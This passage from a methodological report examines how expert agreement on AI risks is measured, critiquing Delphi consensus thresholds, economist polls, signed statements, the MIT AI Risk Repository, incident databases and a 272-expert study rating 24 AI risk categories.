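Under this method, a panel can neither agree nor disagree. A panel of nine agrees if no more than two members rate outside the third of the scale that contains the median. Surveys with a consensus threshold can also produce results that are neither agreement nor disagreement. Panel B did not meet such a threshold, but "absence of consensus" would be the wrong description because its members don't hold conflicting views about whether the harm is likely.

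The method's final label is less helpful because it doesn't always show whether the panel agreed. A procedure counts as "uncertain" if the median is between 4 and 6, or if the panel disagrees, whatever the median. A panel that unanimously answers 5 and one that is split between 1 and 9 therefore produce the same label, and a reader needs the result of the disagreement test to tell them apart.

### How researchers choose a threshold

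Of the 287 studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed, 81% used some form of percentage agreement. The most common cut-offs were 70%, 75% and 80%, but others were as low as 40% or as high as 100%. In 14% of the studies, the required percentage of experts had to give a single answer, such as 5. Under a 75% rule of that kind, neither Panel A nor Panel B would reach consensus.

The choice of threshold is mostly a matter of convention. *Global expert consensus on the importance of secondary stroke prevention* used 75% because that was the median threshold in a review of 100 Delphi studies. *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults* used 85% because its panel was small, which is a better reason because one person can decide the result in a small panel. With 26 experts, the median size of a final round in the review, going from 19 in favour to 20 raises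 agreement from 73% to 77%, which is enough to cross the 75% threshold.

Organisers also describe the same percentage in different words. Schifano and Niederberger mention two proposals for standard labels. In the first, 70% agreement is "high" consensus, 60% is "moderate" and 50% is "low". In the second, "strong consensus" requires 95% and "consensus" requires 75%. A claim with 72% agreement would therefore have high consensus under the first proposal but only a majority under the second.

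The length of the rating scale also affects whether ratings count as a consensus. Lange and colleagues, cited by Schifano and Niederberger, compared scales with three, five and nine points, using a 75% cut-off for each. The nine-point scale produced the most consensus and the five-point scale the least, partly because the number of answers that counted as agreement varied with the scale.

With so many reasonable rules available, organisers should choose one before they see the answers. Otherwise they could choose whether to report Panel B as a consensus. Only 36% of the studies reported fixing the definition in advance, while 3% reported setting it afterwards and 61% didn't report when they set it. Some of those 61% presumably did fix it in advance, but a reader can't tell which. Earlier reviews, summarised in *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* (2020), put the share that fixed it in advance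 between 43% and 89%.

Practice across the field may be worse than the 36% suggests. Schifano and Niederberger excluded 194 of the 490 studies they examined because it was unclear whether the study was a Delphi study or how it determined consensus.

A threshold also hides who disagrees. Suppose 80 computer scientists and 20 biologists rate the claim that AI will help novices make biological weapons. If all the computer scientists agree and all the biologists disagree, the panel reaches 80% agreement, which meets most thresholds even though everyone trained in biology rejects the claim. Reporting each group's results separately would reveal this split.

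### Whether the answer options can show ignorance

If a rating scale has no "don't know" option, unsure experts may pick the middle and appear to agree with each other. Adding such an option doesn't always solve the problem, because most of the commonly used ones can mean more than one thing.

| Answer | What an expert who chooses it may mean |
|---|---|
| Neutral midpoint | The probability is moderate, the evidence is mixed, or "I don't know" |
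| "Uncertain" | The evidence is ambiguous, or "I haven't made up my mind" |
| "Don't know" | There are no good studies, or "I haven't read them" |
| "No opinion" | "This is outside my field", or "I would rather not say" |
| "Insufficient evidence" | The existing studies can't support a judgement |

Only the last of these is clearly a statement about the evidence, like an I statement from the US Preventive Services Task Force. An expert has to know the literature to give that answer responsibly, so a questionnaire needs a separate option for people who don't.

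Schifano and Niederberger found that only 20% of Delphi studies reported offering experts a way to avoid giving a judgement, and some of those used the middle of the scale for it. Most studies used a scale with a midpoint. Schifano and Niederberger warn that if experts choose the midpoint to avoid a judgement, the result may be a consensus of "collective ignorance", and they suggest considering a separate "don't know" option instead.

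Whether a panel reaches consensus can also depend on how organisers count "don't know" answers. *Actionable solutions to address antibody validation failures* (2026) let panellists choose "don't know" for items outside their expertise and left those answers out of the calculations. That is reasonable if panellists use the answer only for that purpose. But suppose that 60 of 100 experts answer "don't know" because there are no good studies, 32 agree (a rating of 4 or 5), and 8 give lower ratings. Leaving out the 60 raises agreement from 32% to 80% (32 of 40), which passes a 75% threshold. Organisers who published only the 80% would be reporting a consensus when most of the panel had found the evidence insufficient.

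One solution is to ask about the claim and the evidence separately. In the stroke study, experts said whether they agreed with each statement and whether the evidence for it was robust. The organisers declared a consensus only if at least 75% agreed on both. If they had published the two results separately, readers could have seen which statements the experts believed without good evidence.

The study of intellectual disability kept the statements that did not meet its threshold for consensus, which is better than dropping them. But it reported them as areas of divergence that reflect "uncertainty or variability in clinical practice", so it is hard to tell whether the experts were unsure or practised differently.

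### What economists mean by "uncertain"

The Clark Center for Global Markets at the University of Chicago's business school regularly polls a panel of leading US economists. Each economist responds to a statement with one of five answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with "uncertain" in the middle, or chooses "no opinion". They also rate their confidence from 1 to 10. According to Adam Smith, Esq., a consultant's blog, "uncertain" is for economists who know the subject and find the evidence ambiguous, while "no opinion" is for those who don't feel qualified to answer.

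It isn't clear that the economists observe this distinction. Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, analysed the panel's answers to 80 questions and merged "uncertain" with "no opinion" because both varied in very similar ways with the characteristics of the economists and the questions. The merged answers do seem to reflect the evidence, though, since they were about 25 percentage points less common on questions with a large academic literature than on questions with none.

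In May 2026, the Clark Center asked economists whether AI use over the next ten years would substantially increase unemployment rates in advanced countries. Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) reports that, weighted by confidence, almost two-thirds were uncertain, a quarter disagreed and fewer than 10% agreed. The economists were less uncertain about pay. More than half agreed that AI would reduce the earnings potential of substantial numbers of high-skilled workers, 36% were uncertain and 13% disagreed.

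Neither result would meet a 75% threshold. The answers on unemployment come closer to a shared view that it is too early to know, which is what Aaron Edlin of Berkeley wrote. But some comments are about the wording. Erik Hurst of Chicago pointed out that when technology has displaced workers in the past, more people have left the labour force, and official unemployment hasn't risen. An economist who thinks this will happen again could expect AI to put many people out of work and still reject the statement. On the Clark Center's European panel, Elias Papaioannou wrote that he was unsure about unemployment but firmly believed that labour force participation would fall. A government that saw only his answer on unemployment would miss the harm he expects.

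Confidence weighting makes more confident answers count for more. An answer with a confidence of 10 presumably counts ten times as much as one with a confidence of 1. The Clark Center's *AI and Productivity Growth*, an earlier poll, lists every economist's vote on whether AI would substantially raise income growth. Eighteen agreed, 19 were uncertain and one disagreed. Weighting hardly changes the result. The share who agree falls from 47% to 46%, and the share who are uncertain stays at about 50%.

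The confidence ratings are more useful for showing what "uncertain" meant to each person. Caroline Hoxby of Stanford answered "uncertain" with a confidence of 10 and explained that she had seen no analysis she found convincing. Richard Thaler of Chicago gave the same answer with a confidence of 1 and wrote, "Seems unlikely but who knows?" The summary chart puts both under "uncertain", although Hoxby was assessing the evidence and Thaler was admitting that he had only a hunch.

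In other cases, weighting by confidence could mislead. If 30 economists answered "uncertain" with a confidence of 1 and five agreed with a confidence of 10, the weighted result would be 63% in favour, although only one in seven had agreed. Gordon and Dahl's results suggest that confidence does partly reflect knowledge, since economists were more confident in their own fields and on questions with a larger literature. But men were also more confident than women, and economists with doctorates from Chicago were more confident than those from Berkeley. Publishing the weighted and unweighted results side by side would be safer.

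Gordon and Dahl start with an unusual definition of consensus, which counts a panel as in consensus if nobody takes the opposite side, however many people are uncertain. In one of their examples, 41% were uncertain and everyone else who gave a view disagreed with the statement. By that standard, the poll on AI and growth missed a consensus by one vote, but with 47% in agreement, it fell far short of a 75% threshold.

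### Do later rounds produce learning or conformity?

Ratings in a Delphi study usually move closer together from round to round, and critics object that experts may simply be giving in to the majority. Schifano and Niederberger cite some evidence for this from Barrios and colleagues, who found that participants were more likely to move towards the group's view when they saw that more than 75% of the group agreed. Some participants may also go along with the majority just to end the study.

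Defenders can reply that the method is designed to limit this pressure by keeping answers anonymous, so a junior researcher needn't worry about contradicting a famous one. Moving towards the majority is also sometimes reasonable, because an expert who learns that most well-informed colleagues disagree has some reason to think again.

That reply justifies the expert's change of mind, but it doesn't justify treating the final agreement as stronger evidence. If 70% agree in the first round and another 15% join them only because they saw that figure, the final 85% is no better evidence for the claim than the original 70% was. It would be better evidence if the 15% had changed their minds because someone pointed out a study they had missed.

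For this reason, some practitioners prefer to send experts each other's arguments instead of the percentages. This works only if the organisers summarise the arguments fairly, and 62% of the studies in the review didn't report how they analysed written comments. Organisers can also publish the first-round ratings and ask everyone who changes an answer to say why. Neither step proves that the final answer is more accurate. Accuracy can be checked only for claims whose outcome later becomes known.

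Agreement can rise even if nobody changes an answer, because people drop out. Among studies whose panels didn't grow, the final panel was on average 19% smaller than the first. If 70 of 100 experts agree with a claim and 19 of the other 30 leave before the last round, agreement rises from 70% to 86%. This is an extreme case, but researchers suspect that people with minority opinions are more likely to leave. One remedy is to invite everyone back to each round, including those who missed the previous one. In an experiment by Boel and colleagues, this gave a response rate of 61%, compared with 46% when the organisers invited only those who had answered the round before.

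### What a list of signatures can show

Experts also express agreement by signing public statements, but a count of signatures doesn't show how many experts were asked to sign. If 500 sign, the organisers may have asked 600 or 10,000. Experts who didn't sign may disagree, be unsure, or never have seen the text. Others may agree with it but dislike one sentence, or avoid signing statements on principle.

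A count of signatures doesn't measure how many experts disagree, which matters most when experts are known to be divided. Shortly before a statement on AI titled "We Must Act Now" appeared in July 2026, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, published a post about research on AI and jobs. He argued that there were five competing ways to measure which jobs are exposed to AI, and that each gave different results (Fortune, 2026). The number of people who signed the statement didn't measure how many economists shared his doubts.

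Organisers of signed statements can fairly say that they aren't trying to measure opinion. A few dozen well-qualified signatories are enough to refute the claim that no serious expert worries about a risk, whatever share of experts they represent. The names are also public, so readers can check the signatories' qualifications, which they often can't do with an anonymous panel.

A signed statement usually contains several claims, and a signature covers all of them. It doesn't show which claims the signatory is sure of, or whether they think a harm is probable or only that it would be very bad. Organisers who want to show the extent of agreement could send the text to a defined group, such as everyone who presented at a certain conference, and let people accept each claim, reject it, or answer "insufficient evidence". They would also have to publish how many people didn't reply.

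## Do lists of AI risks show how well each risk is supported?

Anyone who surveys experts about AI risks needs a list of risks to ask about. Researchers, companies and governments have written dozens of these lists. A list that sorts risks into categories is called a risk taxonomy. It helps people notice risks they would have missed and gives them common names for them. Without one, "privacy" might mean that an AI model shouldn't leak personal details from its training data, or that a government shouldn't spy on its citizens.

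A taxonomy can list risks without indicating which are real. A harm that has already affected thousands of people can be listed next to one that nobody has observed, and the two entries may look the same.

### How researchers built the MIT AI Risk Repository

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a list compiled from other lists. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents. They gathered 17,288 records by searching academic databases in April 2024 for general classifications of AI risk, following citations, and taking suggestions from experts. Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts using software that learned from their decisions and showed them the most promising records first. They stopped when the software no longer found relevant records, leaving 9,343 unscreened.

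The software saved a lot of work but could miss important papers. The reviewers already knew of four key papers, and it had put one of them several thousand places down the queue. They found it only after switching to a different model. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Experts and members of the public later suggested 122 more, of which 31 qualified.

Slattery and colleagues recorded each risk as its source presented it and sorted the risks in two ways. The first, the Causal Taxonomy, classifies each risk by who or what causes the harm, whether it is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. The sources attribute 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to humans, and the rest are mixed or unclear. They place 62% of the risks after deployment and 13% before it. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could use such figures to target interventions. That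 seems risky, because the 42% of entries attributed to AI systems could account for 5% of the actual harm or 95% of it.

The second, the Domain Taxonomy, has seven domains, such as "misinformation", divided into 24 subdomains. Slattery and colleagues started from an existing taxonomy of risks from language models and revised it until the relevant entries fitted. They placed 87% of the entries. Most of the rest were too vague or didn't describe a risk. One person coded each entry, and the team hasn't yet tested whether outsiders would sort the risks the same way.

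Experts can rate how important some of the subdomains are, but can't grade them as true or false, because they aren't claims. "Competitive dynamics" is a possible cause of many harms, and "AI welfare and rights" is a set of ethical questions.

### What the number of mentions measures

The documents mention some subdomains much more often than others.

| Subdomain | Share of documents that mention it | Share of all risks in the database |
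|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 6% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% | 5% |
| Loss of privacy | 56% | 5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals | 49% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 3% |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 26% | 5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% | 1% |
| Multi-agent risks (from AI systems interacting with each other) | 7% | 3% |
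| AI welfare and rights | 3% | Less than 1% |

The first column of figures, in which discrimination ranks first, doesn't measure how many authors accept each risk. The median document covers eight of the 24 subdomains and none covers more than 20, so an author who leaves a risk out may have been writing about something else. The count also doesn't record disagreement, since an author who thinks a risk is imaginary will probably just not list it.

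The mentions are also not independent. Two of the 74 documents are papers by Weidinger and colleagues from 2021 and 2022 on the risks of language models. They share authors, and each covers 13 subdomains, but they count as two documents. Other authors may have copied risks from these papers, which are among the most cited in the collection. If one paper lists a risk and ten others copy it, the risk gets eleven mentions even though nobody has produced new evidence.

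The second column of figures has a different problem, because it depends on how finely authors divide their subject. Three times as many documents mention competitive dynamics as mention multi-agent risks, yet multi-agent risks take up about three times as much of the database. The size of the whole database also depends on this, so its growth doesn't measure how much more dangerous AI has become. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), 13 new frameworks added about 300 categories of risk in December 2024, while nine frameworks added about 600 the following April.

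So the counts are only a rough measure of attention. Attention may be somewhat related to danger, because people write about what worries them, but the connection can't be very close. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* ranked dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics highest for severity, yet these subdomains appear in only about a quarter and a fifth of the documents, respectively.

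Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't capture how likely or severe the risks are, and they call for others to assess this. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the repository's main web page, says that the database links each risk to "supporting evidence". This phrase might mislead readers, because the evidence consists of quotes and page numbers from the source document. These help readers check the database by showing that the document mentions the risk, but they don't show that the risk is real.

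The sources rest on very different kinds of evidence. Among the nine frameworks added in December 2025, one comes from an analysis of 499 publicly reported incidents and another from 135 incidents involving chatbots. A third models the steps by which catastrophes such as a sudden loss of control might happen. Readers have to check the original document to learn whether a risk comes from a reported incident or a modeled scenario.

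### Harm that has happened and harm that could happen

Some classifications do record whether a harm has occurred. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, developed one after its staff annotated about 100 incidents. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, call a harm that definitely occurred a "harm event". A "harm issue" is a case in which harm did not occur but there was a reasonable probability that it could have. A "near-miss" is a harm issue in which harm was imminent.

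The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) similarly distinguishes AI incidents from AI hazards. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm may be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. They define an AI hazard the same way, except that the system's development, use or malfunction "could plausibly lead to" such harm.

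Hoffmann and Frase give the example of a self-driving car that fails to detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle.

| What happens when the car runs the light | CSET's term | OECD's term |
|---|---|---|
| It hits and injures a pedestrian | Harm event | AI incident |
| A pedestrian jumps out of the way just in time | Near-miss | AI hazard |
| Nobody is near the crossing | Harm issue | AI hazard |

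These labels are more informative than a count of mentions, but they aren't grades of evidence. For example, engineers might have a complete recording of the car running the light at an empty crossing and know exactly why it did so, which would make that hazard better documented than many incidents.

It is often unclear whether AI caused the harm in an incident, as in the suicides of heavy chatbot users. CSET counts a harm only if it would not have occurred without the AI system's behaviour, so Hoffmann and Frase exclude the 2017 crash of a driverless metro train in Delhi, because staff had failed to set the brakes after a maintenance check. The OECD's definition is looser and covers harms that AI leads to "directly or indirectly", so a chatbot user's suicide might count as an incident under the OECD's definition but not under CSET's.

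The term "hazard" is also very broad. The OECD doesn't specify in its definition how plausible the harm has to be, and Perset and Aranda include any AI-related risk that could lead to an incident. The car that can't detect red lights is a hazard, and so is human extinction if one finds it plausible. IARC uses the same word more strictly.

Some kinds of harm are also harder to confirm than others. CSET separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, such as discrimination or distress, and its annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one case, an AI-powered camera at a Scottish football match kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, and viewers at home missed much of the game. Some would call that an inconvenience, while others would say the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress. When CSET applied its framework to a database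 of incidents, it gave up trying to separate events from issues for intangible harms. As a result, there is no event-or-issue label for discrimination, the risk mentioned in the most documents in the MIT repository.

### What incident databases can show

CSET used the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project that collects public reports of AI systems causing harm or nearly causing it. Anyone can submit a report. The database had collected more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025 (Hoffmann, 2025, *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*).

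One well-verified incident is enough to refute the claim that a certain harm never happens. Learning from the database how common a harm is is much harder, because the database's counts depend on which cases get reported. Suppose that AI-assisted scams happen 10,000 times in a year and 1% of them are reported, while accidents involving self-driving cars happen 200 times and half are reported. The database would show 100 of each, although the scams were 50 times as common.

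Hoffmann warns that the AI Incident Database overrepresents incidents that grab attention or fit current debates, because it relies on journalism. More than 99% of its reports were in English when Hoffmann and Frase checked in 2023. They also expect it to miss problems that arise before a system is deployed, because developers rarely publish details of their work. The totals also depend on definitions. The database and a similar collection called AIAAIC both show a steep rise in incidents, but their absolute numbers differ substantially.

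The rise in reported incidents could have several causes. People use AI more, so there would be more incidents even if each use were as safe as before. Journalists may also have become more interested in AI and so report a larger share of incidents. To find out whether AI is becoming more dangerous per use, researchers would need to know how often people use each kind of system and what share of the harms gets reported.

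Some harms will never show up as incidents. Hoffmann's examples include damage to education from overreliance on AI and the effect of AI companions on human relationships. These harms build up gradually across many people, so there may be no single event to report. A low incident count is therefore almost no evidence that such a harm is small.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate the severity of each incident in the database, from "negligible" to "catastrophic", for 13 types of harm. It reports that the model's ratings match the consensus of human experts about as closely as two experts' ratings match each other. But "negligible" also covers incidents with no reported harm of that type. If a news story about a chatbot doesn't mention the user's mental health, the psychological harm is rated "negligible", just as it would be if someone had investigated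 and found very little. A separate "not reported" label would distinguish the two cases.

### Why one grade can't cover a whole category

If a panel tried to improve the MIT repository by grading the evidence for each of its 24 subdomains, it would have trouble grading "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm", which contains at least three quite different claims.

| Claim | State of the evidence |
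|---|---|
| Criminals and state-sponsored hackers use chatbots to help with cyberattacks | Documented: Hoffmann cites reports of hackers from four countries using ChatGPT for phishing, and of criminals using it to write malware |
| Armies use AI-enabled weapons in combat | Reported in recent conflicts involving Ukraine and Israel, according to Hoffmann |
| AI will help someone cause a pandemic | Unsettled: the United Nations panel could not draw confident conclusions about the size of this risk |

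If the panel graded the category by its best-supported claim, the pandemic risk would seem well established, and if it used the worst-supported claim, AI-assisted cybercrime would seem speculative. A grade of "medium" would be wrong about both, much as an average rating misrepresents both sides of a split panel.

The mistake gets worse if the panel also grades severity. It might reasonably grade the category "strong evidence, catastrophic severity" even though no single claim in it would earn both grades, because the strong evidence would be about phishing and the catastrophic severity would be about pandemics.

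Slattery and colleagues' description of the category shows how easily different kinds of evidence get mixed. It mentions a small pharmaceutical company that used AI in 2022 to develop 40,000 chemical nerve agents in less than six hours. These were designs on a computer, and nobody was harmed, so the example is evidence of how AI could enable an attack, not a record of one.

Broad categories also look more probable than narrow ones. Suppose a category contains ten independent claims, each with a 10% chance of being true. The chance that at least one is true is about 65% (1 − 0.9^10). Splitting the category into two groups of five lowers the figure to about 41% for each group, although the claims are the same. A ranking of categories by probability therefore depends partly on how the taxonomy groups the claims.

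A single claim can also fit two categories. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* notes that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". The repository puts each entry only in the subdomain that fits best, so the sources' claims about biological weapons may be split between the two.

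Experts could address this by grading claims instead of categories. Each claim would specify who uses AI to do what, how much more harm they cause than they could have without it, and by when. Grading all 1,725 entries this way would take too long, and many repeat each other, but a panel could grade a few claims from each subdomain.

Claims can be split too finely, because each narrower claim has fewer studies behind it. A claim about one chatbot and one virus would almost always be graded "insufficient evidence". GRADE's rule of splitting only for a credible reason could limit this. Under that rule, a panel on AI could grade phishing and pandemics separately because the evidence for them is of a different kind, but it would have no such reason to separate North Korean phishing from Iranian phishing.

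## What did 272 experts agree on when they rated 24 AI risks?

Slattery and colleagues called for others to assess how likely and how severe the risks in their repository are. Saeri, Graham, Noetel and colleagues, including Slattery, tried to do this in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study released in June 2026. They asked 272 experts how much harm each of the repository's 24 subdomains would cause over five years, who is vulnerable, and who is responsible for addressing it.

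The best-known results are the estimates of how likely each risk is to cause a catastrophe, but Saeri and colleagues applied a consensus threshold only to the ratings of vulnerability and responsibility. The experts agreed on many of those ratings.

### Who took part

To qualify as an expert, a person needed three substantial publications on AI risk or governance, or two years in a relevant job, for example at an AI lab, university, think tank or government agency. Most of the panel met both conditions. The members came from 37 countries, though 79% of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe. Only nine said they worked for a company that builds the most advanced AI models.

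Saeri and colleagues recruited the experts in four ways. They emailed people from a database of authors and conference attendees, asked for the names of colleagues, posted a public form where people could nominate themselves, and approached others through professional networks. Of the 826 people they invited in the first two ways, 163 (20%) completed the survey. For the other two, nobody knows how many people saw the invitation and ignored it.

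The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw histograms of the group's ratings and read each other's anonymous comments. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed every round, and the dropout rate was close to the average in health research.

Fewer than 272 experts rated the severity of any one risk, because each expert rated only the subdomains they said they knew about. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. This selection kept people from guessing about subjects they had never studied, but people who specialise in a risk may also be the ones who worry about it most.

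### What counted as a catastrophe

For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. Someone might give 30 points to "minor", 40 to "substantial", 20 to "severe" and 10 to "catastrophic". That expert's probability of catastrophe is 10%, and their mean severity is 3.1 on a scale of 1 to 5.

The scale describes each level for ten kinds of harm, including these three.

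| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
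| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

A harm could reach a level by any of the ten routes, so an expert who expected a catastrophe didn't necessarily expect anyone to die. Experts used the same box on the form whether they were thinking of a pandemic or a financial loss. One panellist wrote that AI-assisted scams already exceed the catastrophic level of $20 billion a year, a figure the panellist apparently got by dividing $100 billion by the five years. Another pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 each lost a year's work, the loss would count as catastrophic even if almost everyone else was doing well.

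The financial column also has a gap. Saeri and colleagues raised the catastrophic level from $10 billion to $100 billion because some AI-related risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, but they didn't raise the top of the "severe" level. One expert asked which level to choose for a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion.

Saeri and colleagues describe a "don't know" option for vulnerability and responsibility, but not for severity. Experts who had a view on severity but weren't sure of it could spread their points across the levels. But an expert with no idea might put 20 points on each level, and the average would then include that expert's 20% chance of catastrophe, even though they meant to express ignorance.

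The experts did this twice for each risk, under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to address the risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second description short to avoid anchoring people on a particular budget. They accept that experts may have pictured different policies.

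### How likely the panel thought catastrophe was

Under business as usual, the experts' mean estimate of the probability of catastrophe by 2030 was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The five risks with the highest mean severity are below.

| Risk | Experts in this area | Mean severity (1–5) | Mean probability of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
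| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

The five risks with the highest mean severity are not the five most likely to cause a catastrophe. The experts gave misalignment about a 17% probability of catastrophe and governance failure about 14%, both higher than false information. False information made the top five because the experts gave more weight to the severity levels just below catastrophe. The severity scores are so close together that their order in the table means very little.

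With pragmatic mitigations, no risk fell below 5%, and five stayed above 10%. Three of those five are in the table, and the other two are environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). The figure for environmental harm comes from at most 34 people.

The comparison between the scenarios comes closest to showing agreement on severity. Saeri and colleagues tested whether individual experts rated severity lower under mitigations than under business as usual, and found a large and consistent shift for all 24 risks. So the experts largely agreed that mitigations would help, which is unsurprising because the scenario stipulates cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. They were not asked which measures would work.

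### Why a narrow interval doesn't mean agreement

The intervals in the table show how precisely the survey estimates the panel's mean. To calculate them, a computer draws many random samples from the real answers, allowing repeats, and takes the mean of each sample. Each interval covers the middle 95% of those means and roughly indicates how different the result might have been if Saeri and colleagues had recruited other experts in the same way.

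The interval doesn't show how far apart the experts are, because it shrinks as the panel grows, even if the experts are just as divided. Suppose three panels gave these answers about dangerous capabilities.

| Hypothetical panel | Mean | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 120 experts: 80% of them answer 8%, and 20% answer 75% | 21.4% | 16.6–26.2% |
| 120 experts: half answer 15%, and half answer 28% | 21.5% | 20.3–22.7% |
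| 12,000 experts, divided like the first panel | 21.4% | 20.9–21.9% |

The third panel has the narrowest interval, although a fifth of its members think catastrophe probable and the rest think it unlikely.

The first panel's interval is almost the same as the published one. The real answers were surely less tidy than two blocks, but we can estimate their spread from the published interval. If all 120 experts gave an estimate, the standard deviation was about 27 percentage points, which is larger than the mean. Since nobody can answer less than 0%, that much spread requires a lot of low answers and some very high ones. Saeri and colleagues describe the same pattern, writing that experts "diverge sharply" on how much probability to give catastrophic outcomes, and that the disagreement about severity was greatest there.

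The researchers had a reason not to apply a consensus threshold to severity, since the usual rules are for single ratings and each expert gave a whole distribution. But they could have published the shares of experts who put the probability of catastrophe below 1%, between 1% and 10%, and above 10%. This would have shown whether most experts were above 10% or a minority had pulled the mean above it.

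The count of 18 risks might easily have been 15 or 20. The interval for false information starts at 8.9%, so a similar panel could plausibly have put that risk below 10%. The same is probably true of other risks with means just above 10%, especially those with few raters. Saeri and colleagues call 10% a descriptive reference level and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across it.

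### What the experts did agree on

The experts gave ordinary ratings from 1 to 5 for vulnerability and responsibility. Saeri and colleagues set a threshold, which they state in three different ways.

| Where the rule appears | Ratings within one point of the median | Ratings exactly on the median |
|---|---|---|
| Methods section | At least 90% | More than 60% |
| Supplement, on the study's design | At least 90% | More than 50% |
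| Descriptions of the figures | At least 90% | No requirement |

The figure descriptions probably abbreviate the rule. In the supplement, Saeri and colleagues explain that they thought it too lax to declare a consensus when experts are evenly split across three points of the scale, which the figures' version would allow. The difference between 50% and 60% is harder to explain. Panel B from the earlier table, with 55% of its ratings on the median, would pass the supplement's rule but fail the one in the methods section. Anyone using the marked results needs to know which rule produced them.

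The experts reached consensus on many points, whichever rule was used to define it. They rated AI users and "affected stakeholders", such as members of the public, as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks. They rated companies that supply computing power and data as minimally vulnerable to most of them. They gave developers of general-purpose AI high or primary responsibility for nearly every risk, with consensus in most cases, and gave governments, regulators and standards bodies similar ratings. They also agreed that the information sector is very vulnerable to disinformation and loss of privacy, and that the national security sector is very vulnerable to weapons and cyberattacks.

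One panellist objected to holding developers responsible for discrimination, comparing it to blaming knife makers for stabbings. Another wrote that the majority's view of who is responsible for security flaws "doesn't reflect reality", because the organisations that deploy a model control how it is secured. Some experts changed their ratings and explained why. One raised their estimates for competitive dynamics after reading comments that traced several kinds of disaster back to companies cutting corners.

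Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. When the median vulnerability rating was 5 ("extremely vulnerable"), 81% of the results reached consensus, compared with 14% when the median was 3 ("moderately vulnerable").

Part of that gap may come from the rule. The median can only be 5 if more than half of the experts answer 5, so any such result automatically meets the supplement's second condition and is most of the way to meeting the stricter one. A median of 3 doesn't guarantee this, since the experts' answers could be spread over the whole scale. The first condition, however, is easier to meet with a median of 3, because three answers are within one point of 3 and only two are within one point of 5. Without the full distributions, we can't tell how much of the difference between 81% and 14% comes from the rule.

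Finally, Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to pick up to three of the 24 risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most popular choice, picked by 26.8% of experts. Next came power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). If everyone had picked three at random, each risk would have got about 12.5%, or roughly half the leading risk's share. Overlapping categories, such as weapons and dangerous capabilities, probably split some of the vote. Still, no risk was chosen by a majority, and Saeri and colleagues describe the result as "dispersion rather than consensus".

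### When the question was at fault

The panel also rated "AI welfare and rights", which concerns how people should treat AI systems that might be able to suffer. Saeri and colleagues left these ratings out of their figures. The severity scale covered harm to people, institutions and the environment, but not to AI systems. The list of potentially vulnerable groups didn't include AI systems either.

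So the experts answered different questions. One thought it more than 99.999% likely that the risk amounts to nothing, but added that otherwise the suffering might be many times worse than all of factory farming. Another was thinking mostly of harm to humans caused by people who wrongly believe that an AI system is conscious and make bad decisions. A low rating might mean that the expert thought AI systems can't suffer, or that the expert thought they might but the scale had no way to record it. Saeri and colleagues warn against taking the low ratings as a judgement that the risk is unimportant.

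There was no usable measurement for this risk, so leaving it out of the figures was right. Reporting an absence of consensus would be wrong, because the experts weren't giving conflicting answers about the same claim, and so would reporting insufficient evidence. But the risk still counts as one of the 24 in the finding that every risk had at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophe.

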